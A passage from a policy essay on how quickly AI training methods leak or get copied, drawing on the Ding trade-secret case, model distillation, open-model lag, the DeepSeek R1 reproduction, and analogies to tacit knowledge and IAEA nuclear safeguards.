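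On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He let the seven trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for a systematic theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, as reported in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

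The law is a slow way to keep an algorithm from competitors. Ding began copying in 2022, and prosecutors first charged him in March 2024. Punishing him may deter others, but a court can't make a competitor unlearn what it has read. The case also gives a misleading picture of what leaks, because 2,000 pages on a cloud account are good evidence, while someone who memorized a single sentence would probably never be charged.

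### Copying what a model does

Outsiders can also learn from a model they are allowed to use. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to one model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, to produce similar answers. Google researchers developed an early form of the technique in 2015, and companies routinely use it on their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast and cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models.

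The dispute in 2026 is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all said that Chinese firms did this to them. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that it judged to be attempts at distillation. The accusers are reporting their own findings, and they allege a breach of their terms of service. Toner nevertheless thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies are distilling American models.

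Distillation copies a teacher model's behaviour, so the student's developer sees the teacher's answers but learns nothing directly about the architecture, optimiser, data mixture or schedule that produced them. If Anthropic had trained a model with an unknown optimiser that halved the compute needed, a competitor could collect a billion of the model's answers and still not know how the optimiser worked. The competitor would also need its own training recipe to use the answers. Toner says distillation can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of its work, but not steal a whole model.

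If each of the 16 million interactions yielded 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 16 billion tokens. Olmo Hybrid trained on 6 trillion, about 375 times as many. Distillation on this scale therefore couldn't replace the main body of training data. It could still matter a lot in post-training, where developers use much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples and where good worked answers are expensive to get from people.

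Part of a laboratory's advantage lies in its training data, and a competitor that distills the laboratory's model to recreate that data obtains something the laboratory meant to keep secret. Toner thinks this could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. A developer can make distillation harder by watching for suspicious accounts and blocking them, but it will also block some honest customers, and it can't prevent distillation entirely while it sells the model.

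Toner mainly warns against attributing too much of Chinese developers' progress to theft. She says that public information doesn't show how much distillation has helped them, and she doubts that it is the main reason they keep up. She thinks several other factors, both legitimate and illegitimate, matter at least as much, and she describes Chinese AI scientists as innovative. Moonshot's published fix for Muon supports her view.

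### How far open models lag behind

Developers with enough chips don't all reach the same level at about the same time, which suggests that secrets don't leak immediately. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

Epoch combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, its researchers found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The number of days since then is that day's lag. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

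The four-month lag depends on a generous rule, which treats an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of repeated calculations on resampled test results. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The true gap may be larger still, since closed laboratories sometimes don't release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores.

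An earlier Epoch AI study found that the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025. An October 2026 study on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This differs from the lag between open and closed models, because American companies also release open models and some Chinese models are closed.

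Test scores also don't always reflect changes in usefulness. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, an open model that drew wide attention in January 2025. But they think two recent open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding jobs that companies pay Anthropic for.

An open model can catch up with a closed one in at least four ways, so the lag between them doesn't measure how long a secret lasts. When an open model catches up after four months, its developer may have learned the method from a new employee, discovered it independently, trained on the closed model's answers, or kept its old recipe and bought more chips. Epoch's measure would be the same in every case. Developers of open models also keep secrets, since they can release a model's weights without releasing its recipe.

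Some arithmetic shows how badly compute and secrecy are entangled. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about three every year, while the training compute of leading models grows about fivefold. Together that makes a factor of 15 a year, so a lag of t months corresponds to a factor of

15^(t/12)

in effective compute. For four months this comes to about 2.5. A developer that knew every secret of the leading laboratory but had only 40% of its training compute would therefore be about four months behind. So would a developer with equal compute whose methods were 2.5 times less efficient. In the first case secrecy has failed completely, and in the second it is the whole explanation.

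Measuring compute would help to separate the two, and what outsiders know about it suggests that the followers are doing more than waiting for chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). By the formula, a developer with a tenth of the training compute would be about ten months behind, all else being equal. Yet Zhipu's open model GLM-5.3 trails by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Leaked methods, distillation or Zhipu's own discoveries could each explain the smaller gap. So could the way the companies divide their spending, because much of Anthropic's compute goes to serving customers rather than training.

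The lag can also be shorter than the time a method stays secret. A laboratory might use a new method privately for six months before releasing a model built with it. If an open model matched that release four months later using the same method, Epoch would record a lag of four months, even though the laboratory might have had the method to itself for as long as ten.

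## What it costs to copy know-how

A laboratory that gets hold of a competitor's method still has to turn it into a better model. Sending a ten-kilobyte description costs almost nothing, but making the method work on the laboratory's own systems can take anywhere from an afternoon to years of trial and error. Using it at scale then requires a large training run and software that keeps thousands of chips busy.

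Someone who receives an algorithm still has to make it work and run it at scale, but people who call algorithms free to copy usually mean only that sending them is free. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a leak could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. That is true only if getting the method to work and running it at scale costs the recipient much less than the original developer spent.

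### Forty-eight products and their imitators

In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) measured what companies spend to copy each other's products, using data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. They chose the firms and products more or less at random. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what an imitator would have to spend. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long (Mansfield, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*).

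The cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90% for about half of the products. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing.

The 65% isn't the price of knowledge alone, because Mansfield counted everything an imitator spends before the product goes on sale, including the factory and the marketing. Suppose that knowledge makes up a share k of the innovator's cost, and that the imitator has to repeat a fraction c of that share and all of the rest. The cost ratio is then

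1 − k + ck

If k is 40%, a ratio of 65% means that the imitator repeats only an eighth of the research. If k is 70%, the imitator repeats half of it. The average is therefore consistent with both cheap and expensive copying of knowledge. Products that cost at least as much to copy as to invent are harder to reconcile with cheap copying, because the imitator must do at least as much research as the inventor, whatever the value of k.

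Mansfield attributes many of those cases to know-how. The innovator had long experience with related products and processes, which no patent disclosed and competitors couldn't easily get. Patents made less difference. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of 11%, though by about 30% for prescription drugs. Competitors could often work out cheaply what a new drug consisted of and start making it, so drug companies needed legal protection more. Some algorithms, such as Muon's one-line rule, are also cheap to copy.

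### Lasers that worked only for some

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case in which the written description of a device was far from enough to copy it. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got beyond about half that pressure. The laser was small, and the equipment cost only £500 to £2,000. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

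In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins traced seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser by the summer of 1971. He interviewed their members, and later those of the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Collins added in *Changing Order* (1985) that nobody succeeded when the informant was a middleman who had not built the device.

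Some of what the builders needed was tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully write down and that they learn mainly through practice and personal contact. Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives an example. The circuit diagram was correct but did not give the length of the wire to the top electrode. A physicist working from it would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire was then too long, and its inductance (its opposition to a sudden change in current) stopped the laser from working. People who had visited another laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and built one too.

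Experts could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which a second laboratory found impossible. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had used aluminium banister rail. Both were completely successful. Collins estimates that co-operation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, about the price of a laser.

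But the British universities were also competing with one another. Scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions but didn't volunteer anything, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". So the failures reflect both what people could not write down and what they chose to withhold. The difference matters for AI because a developer can fix withholding by publishing more. A later article on the laser did include scale drawings and part numbers, but one American group began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct.

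The delay can be much longer than six months. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western physicists first managed to repeat them in 1999, about 20 years later, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

### What the copier already knows

The number of visits a British laboratory needed depended partly on how much its staff already knew. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal developed a general theory of this in their 1990 paper *Absorptive Capacity*. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects, and that firms build it mainly as a by-product of their own research.

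On this view, research gives a firm both new results and the ability to use other people's, so a company that closes its laboratory and relies on its competitors' publications will gradually lose the ability to understand them. Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea on survey answers from American research managers and found that, as the theory predicts, firms tended to spend more on research in fields where outside knowledge was harder to learn from. Because the evidence is a correlation across industries, it is stronger support for the claim that absorptive capacity matters than for any estimate of how much.

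The effort needed to copy an idea therefore depends on who is copying it. A laboratory that already trains large models may need a week to adopt a competitor's new optimiser. A ministry that has never trained a large model could receive the same ten kilobytes and be unable to use them.

### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

If part of a technology exists only in people's skills, the technology might disappear once those people retire. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, have been uninvented. Textbooks would still explain the physics, but building a bomb again would be more like inventing it than copying it.

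In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi draw historical evidence from states that tried to copy the first American design. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, yet they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, with help from scientists who had worked on the original, but took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a noticeably different design.

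These delays are weaker evidence than they look. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by the war, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, and would have had to do so even with perfect instructions. The four years therefore include time spent producing plutonium as well as time spent learning, much as Mansfield's figures cover factories as well as research.

There is also a well-known case on the other side. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how, in the 1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked three young physicists without weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. The laboratory's reviewers judged the design credible. But nobody built the bomb, so the experiment never reached the stage at which the laser builders had failed.

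Mackenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who insisted that their design programs, some of them a million lines long, did not replace human judgement. Those programs only predict what a bomb would do, and somebody still has to build it, whereas running a training script for a language model produces the model. Code can therefore carry much more of the know-how in AI than drawings can in laser or bomb design. If every AI research team broke up tomorrow, the published scripts would still run, but the skill of getting a new method to work, or of finding out why a large run has gone wrong, might fade.

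### A recipe that anyone can run again

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which the training recipe is almost completely written down. Contestants train a language model with 124 million weights until its loss on FineWeb, a collection of web text, falls to 3.28. Everyone uses one machine with eight H100 chips, and the shortest time wins. The first time to beat, in May 2024, was 45 minutes. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) reports that contestants had cut the time to under three minutes a year later. In June 2026, Wang (2026) announced on social media that an AI system from the company Recursive had lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, which is about 35 times as fast as the original 45 minutes.

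Muon began as one of these improvements. Others include lower-precision arithmetic and more efficient versions of attention, the operation that relates tokens to each other. More recent gains have been smaller and more numerous. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025 with rough estimates of the time each saved. Varying how far back the model looks saved about four seconds, and a faster attention program called FlashAttention 3 saved three. Ten changes to the model or the training method saved about 19 seconds in total. The other six were pure engineering that got the same chips to do their work faster, and they saved about nine seconds, roughly a third of the total. Someone copying the work on a different make of chip might have to redo much of that engineering.

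Every record comes with the full training script. The project's instructions, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, give one command to set up the software, one to download the data and one to train the model. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, running eight for 77 seconds costs about 50 cents, excluding set-up. Zhao and colleagues reran the human records on their own machines and got almost exactly the same times, whereas none of Collins's laser builders could reproduce a working laser from written sources alone.

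Even here, the script alone isn't quite enough. One early record came purely from a newer version of PyTorch. The instructions therefore also specify the versions of the main software libraries, much as a better laser article would have given the length of the wire.

The speedrun's contestants write down an unusual amount about their methods, and its runs are unusually small. Assuming ordinary efficiency, a 77-second run uses roughly a millionth of the compute that went into Olmo Hybrid. A method that wins at this size may help a large model less, so someone who copies it still has to test it at a larger scale.

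### From o1 to R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI didn't publish the training method. It hid the model's full reasoning from users, apart from a few published examples, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

Competitors still learned a good deal from the announcement. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It also published graphs showing that o1's scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think per question. Above all, o1 proved that the approach worked. Suppose a laboratory has eight possible research directions, each costs $5 million to test, and exactly one works. Testing them in random order costs $22.5 million on average. If a competitor's announcement narrows the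 choice to two, the average falls to $7.5 million. The laboratory also learns from the announcement that one of the directions works, which it couldn't have known before.

OpenAI left out how it calculated the rewards for training o1, what problems it trained on, and whether the model needed a special search procedure. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible reasoning steps, or that a second model graded each step. DeepSeek later reported that it had tried both ideas without success and had found a simpler method.

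OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, but DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and a paper describing the method. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and the full version of o1 scored 79.2%.

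The core of DeepSeek's method is short. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a simple program checks each one and gives it a reward r, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then strengthens or weakens each answer in proportion to

(r − average r of the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

If one answer in four is right, the right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one. When DeepSeek used this method on a model with no other reasoning training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%.

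DeepSeek had published this way of comparing answers in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. It also had V3, a large and capable base model, and a team that had written the software to train it. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a firm needs related knowledge of its own to make use of outside ideas. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, about 5% of the roughly $5.6 million it gave for V3's final training run. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments. The method was thus fairly cheap to add for a company that had already paid for the base model, the training software and the earlier research.

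Reasoning models were easy to rediscover, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast them with subtler training tricks, so R1 is not proof that a competitor can rediscover every secret in four months. DeepSeek may also have had undisclosed help. OpenAI suspected it of distilling OpenAI's models, while DeepSeek has said that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples those models produced.

Once R1's method was public, small copies appeared within days. Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues released TinyZero on 24 January 2025. In an experiment that cost less than $30, they trained a model with 3 billion weights to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations and check its own work. The smallest model they tried, with half a billion weights, learned only to guess.

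A larger reproduction was much harder. In a project called DAPO, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published method to a model with 32 billion weights. Their first attempt scored 30 points on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47 for the same base model. They traced the gap to problems such as noisy rewards and a loss of variety in the model's answers, and made several changes to the method. By March 2025 they had reached 50 points with half as many training steps as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's paper had described the central idea correctly, but competent specialists still had to work out what made it stable. This took them under two months, compared with the four years that Soviet scientists spent on the bomb.

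### Cheap and expensive parts of a recipe

The easiest know-how to copy is a fact that saves somebody a search, such as that an approach works or that it fails. A company that sells its model can hardly avoid revealing that its approach works. Failures can be just as quick to describe. DeepSeek's account of its failure with tree search is only a couple of paragraphs long and may have saved other laboratories months. But companies publish far fewer failures than successes, so most knowledge of failures spreads when staff change jobs.

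Formulas and model architectures are easy to copy if the copier can test them quickly. An optimiser or a rule for comparing answers can be written in a line or two. An open model comes with a file that gives the number and size of its layers.

Data is harder to reproduce. A set of cleaning rules may be short, but the copier has to run them over billions of web pages. Reasoning models also need large collections of problems with reliable answers, which somebody has to write or check. A leaked description of such a collection saves the copier some planning but little of the work. If the collection itself leaks, copying becomes easy again, because data is as nonrival as code.

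The most expensive know-how to copy is probably how to run the recipe on thousands of chips. Chips fail, and the loss sometimes jumps without warning. Software that works well in one data centre may be slow in the next, and the Moonshot engineers had to write some of their own code before they could use Muon on a large model. Engineers learn to handle such problems mostly from experience. This skill is the closest thing in AI to the laser builders' tacit knowledge, and a copier can practise it only with a large number of chips, which could be counted under an agreement.

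### Agents that copy from hints

If AI agents could do the work of getting a method to run, a copier would need fewer experienced people. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues used the speedrun to test whether agents can do this work. They gave an agent the training script of one record and asked it to match the next, sometimes with a hint. The hint was pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), a plain-text description, a short imitation of a research paper, or a combination of these. The team made 6,840 agent runs across 19 such tasks, and each agent had up to 20 hours to run its attempts.

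They scored each attempt by the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the human contestants cut the time from ten minutes to eight and an agent cuts it to nine, the agent scores 50%. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini model, reached about 40% with pseudocode and 46% with all three hints.

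The form of the hint mattered a lot. o3-mini recovered 40 to 43% with pseudocode but only 12 to 25% with the imitation research paper describing the same change. DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and produced programs that crashed. When the agent had to build each improvement on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60% of the first, about 20% of the second and none of the third. The models may have seen some of the solutions in their training data, which would inflate the scores.

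By 2026 those models were well behind the best ones, and newer agents did much better in a related test. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company let two coding agents work for two weeks on another version of the contest. In this version, contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings, and the model that needs the fewest training steps wins. The agents, one using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, made about 10,000 runs in total. Claude's best run needed 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5's needed 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

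The agents got their results largely by copying. They could read the proposals that human contestants had posted, and they were good at implementing, tuning and combining them. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents also weren't always good at noticing what they could copy. Claude found Contra-Muon, a human contestant's variant that became central to its best result, only because the company had to restart Claude after it had stopped working. GPT-5.5 first tested two nearly identical methods 74 hours apart. Prime Intellect's staff also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

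The two experiments are hard to compare because the 2026 agents could read other people's working code, while the 2025 agents had only hints, and the 2026 agents also had far more attempts. Prime Intellect also wrote its own report and calls the experiments rough. Still, the 2025 agents were poor at copying, recovering less than half of a known improvement, while the 2026 agents were useful enough to assemble a record from other people's proposals. For small models, at least, agents have probably made it much easier to get a published method working.

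The agents in Prime Intellect's test replaced experience with trial and error, which takes computing power. Their 10,000 runs used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, or roughly $42,000 at $3 an hour. At the same price, a single run on the scale of Olmo Hybrid would cost about $500,000, and 10,000 of them about $5 billion. An agent working on large models therefore has to choose its experiments carefully, but these agents sometimes dropped promising methods because they hadn't tuned the basic settings first.

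## What nuclear inspectors can measure

A government that obtains the design of a nuclear weapon still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build one. Both are heavy and radioactive, and producing them requires special plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, therefore tracks the material and pays much less attention to what people know. Its combination of bookkeeping, measurement and inspection is called safeguards.

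### Eight kilograms within a month

The IAEA bases its targets on the "significant quantity", which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The figures allow for material lost during manufacturing, so they differ from the critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

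Inspectors also need to notice a loss before the state can use the material. The table combines the detection targets in the IAEA's 2001 edition with the 2022 estimates of how long a state would need to make weapon parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Target for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
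| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA may accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded that no undeclared nuclear material or activity exists.

The IAEA bases its conversion times on the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built the plants it needs, rehearsed the work with substitute materials, and made, assembled and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. It therefore doesn't have to judge how good the state's weapon designers are.

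### Balancing the books

Inspectors divide a nuclear site into areas and keep an account for each, much as a warehouse does. Over a period, usually a year, they calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a storage facility opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should hold 550 kg at the end. If the operator finds 549 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1 kg.

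Where the material sits in sealed cans or fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. Inspectors don't have to open every can. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans of 2 kg each, and somebody has emptied four of them to get 8 kg. The IAEA's formula for the number of cans to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of cans, D is the number that somebody has tampered with, and β is the chance of missing all of them that the inspectors will accept. For a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four, they must check 438 cans. A more patient thief might take 100 grams from each of 80 cans. The inspectors would then need to check only 29, but with instruments good enough to notice that 5% of the contents had gone.

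Liquids and powders are harder to account for because they can't be counted, every measurement has some error, and a little material sticks to pipes and filters. In a plant that handles material in these forms, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is rarely zero. It can even be negative, which means that the plant measured more plutonium than its records show.

### An error of ten significant quantities

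The problem is worst in large reprocessing plants, which cut up spent reactor fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate out the plutonium. Japan's plant at Rokkasho is designed to process 800 tons of spent fuel and separate up to 8 tons of plutonium a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American research institute.

For such plants, the IAEA's 2001 glossary expects a measurement uncertainty of 1% of throughput. This is one standard deviation, written σ. With 8,000 kg of plutonium a year,

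σ = 0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg

or ten significant quantities. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the annual MUF will be more than 80 kg away from zero in about one year out of three, even when nobody has taken anything.

An inspector who wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm has to set the alarm at 1.645σ, or about 132 kg. To be 95% sure of setting it off, a loss has to be larger by the same amount again:

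3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

This is about 33 significant quantities. If somebody takes only 8 kg, the alarm goes off about 6% of the time, hardly more than the 5% when nothing is missing. A government that had put the chance of such a theft at 20% would lower it only to 19.8% after a year without an alarm.

The physicist Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a similar estimate for Rokkasho in 1990, of 246 kg. Lyman (2005) revisited Miller's argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and found that the basic difficulty remained. A state could exploit this difficulty through what the IAEA calls diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). The operator falsifies nothing and hopes that the loss will pass for measurement error.

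Inspectors can detect smaller losses at smaller plants. A small German plant at Karlsruhe, which ran from 1971 to 1990, produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year. The same 1% is 3 kg there, and inspectors could expect to detect a loss of about 10 kg, which is close to their goal.

### What inspectors add to the accounts

The simplest improvement is to draw up the balance more often. In a month, a plant of Rokkasho's size would handle about 667 kg of plutonium, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg. The smallest loss that inspectors could expect to detect within the month falls from 263 kg to about 22 kg. A large plant can't stop and empty its tanks every month, so operators estimate what is in them while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy.

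But how much frequent balances help depends on the kind of error. If each month's errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the uncertainty for the year is about 23 kg. If an instrument always reads 1% too high, the monthly errors add up to the full 80 kg, and a thief who took less than a kilogram a month could still go undetected.

Inspectors therefore also monitor the doors, hatches and pipes through which eight kilograms of plutonium would have to leave. The IAEA installs cameras, radiation detectors at gateways, and fibre-optic seals that record every opening. It also checks the building against its drawings so that inspectors know where the pipes go. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to measure the material again to find out whether any is missing.

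These methods took decades to develop. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces them from the IAEA's first inspection of a reprocessing plant, at West Valley, New York, in 1969. The inspectors there mostly watched the operator take measurements and copied the readings. At Karlsruhe, inspectors collected charts of the liquid levels in 25 tanks, which an operator would have struggled to falsify consistently. They also learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, which kept undissolved bits of fuel out of the accounts. Later, the IAEA began analysing samples itself, eventually in laboratories on site. Ehinger and Johnson stress that inspectors have to be involved while the plant is still being designed. At one time, the IAEA received the design details only six months before a plant was due to start.

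The combined chance of detection from cameras, seals and scales is hard to calculate. Together they make stealing plutonium from a declared plant much harder than you would expect from the 6% figure, but they require extensive access and the operator's co-operation.

### Lost plutonium at Tokai and Sellafield

Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, collected cases in which measurements of nuclear material didn't match the records. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, the MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. Much of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment, but the operator's measurements of this powder were off by about 15%, so the IAEA couldn't rule out that at least 8 kg was actually missing. The operator at first refused to cut the equipment open. It relented after the dispute became public, spent $100 million on cleaning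 and new equipment, and reported in November 1996 that it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

In 2005 staff discovered a leaking pipe at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield. The leaked liquid contained about 190 kg of plutonium. About eight months after the leak began, the plant's safeguards department gave the first warning when it noticed that the plutonium it measured no longer matched what the spent fuel should have contained. This delay suggests that the target of detecting the loss of 8 kg within one month is hard to meet in practice.

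Both cases are more than 20 years old, and Lyman chose them to show failures. They also show that a discrepancy gives inspectors something to investigate. The plutonium at Tokai was still in the equipment, and at Thorp it was on the floor of a sealed cell. A company that suspects a training method has leaked has no missing material to trace, because its own copy is still complete.

### Dust, krypton and shock waves

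Accounts cover only the material that a state has declared. To detect undeclared material, inspectors look for traces that nuclear work leaves behind. In swipe sampling, they wipe walls and equipment with very clean cotton cloths, which they send to a laboratory. Analysts can pick out single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measure their isotopes. A particle of highly enriched uranium in a plant that has declared only low-enriched uranium needs an explanation. Inspectors also wipe their own hands and clothes beforehand, in case they are carrying particles from elsewhere.

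In 2003 the IAEA took such samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran. Iran had refitted the building, but the samples still contained enriched uranium. Iran then admitted testing centrifuges there with uranium gas. The most highly enriched particles were misleading, however, because they had probably arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan. The IAEA took about two years to work this out.

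Reprocessing also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that forms in reactor fuel and stays there until the fuel is cut open. Krypton reacts with almost nothing, so it is hard to trap, and plants generally release it through the stack. In principle, a detector downwind could reveal a secret plant. But krypton-85 has a half-life of almost 11 years, so gas from decades of declared reprocessing is still in the air, and emissions from a small or distant plant may not stand out. The IAEA also can't demand access to sample the environment over a wide area until its Board of Governors has approved the method.

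A nuclear explosion is much harder to hide. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has still not entered into force, but most of its monitoring network is running. The plan includes 170 seismic stations, 80 stations that test the air for radioactive particles, and others that detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere. An underground explosion produces different seismic waves from an earthquake because it pushes rock outwards on all sides, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. Half of the air stations are also meant to detect radioactive xenon, which can seep out of the ground after a test.

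In October 2006, seismic stations recorded North Korea's first nuclear test, which was smaller than a kiloton. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon from it. After the second test, in 2009, the seismic signal was clear, but no station found any radioactive trace.

### Why these measurements work

In a material balance, inspectors subtract the plutonium they have found from the amount there should be. This works because chemical processing moves plutonium between tanks without creating or destroying it, and it forms in reactors and decays according to known rules. Plutonium is also a rival good in Romer's sense, since 8 kg in one warhead can't also be in another.

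The remote methods rely on physical effects that nuclear work can hardly avoid. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and plutonium emits neutrons. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which had the same first stage. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The article says that software, by contrast, "leaves nothing to weigh or count", but that the computing resources behind it have a measurable footprint.

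Inspection is also easier when equipment has few other uses. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology in work described in the security magazine War on the Rocks. A silo is large, doesn't move and looks like little else. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors may have to look at a company's legitimate secrets to find out which. A reprocessing plant is more like a silo. Nobody needs one for ordinary chemistry, so finding an undeclared one is strong evidence of a violation.

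### Iran's weapon calculations

Designing a weapon has few of these features. It includes calculations, electronics, and tests of ordinary explosives, and much of it needs no uranium or plutonium. The IAEA also has a weaker right to investigate this work, because its normal agreements with states are about nuclear material.

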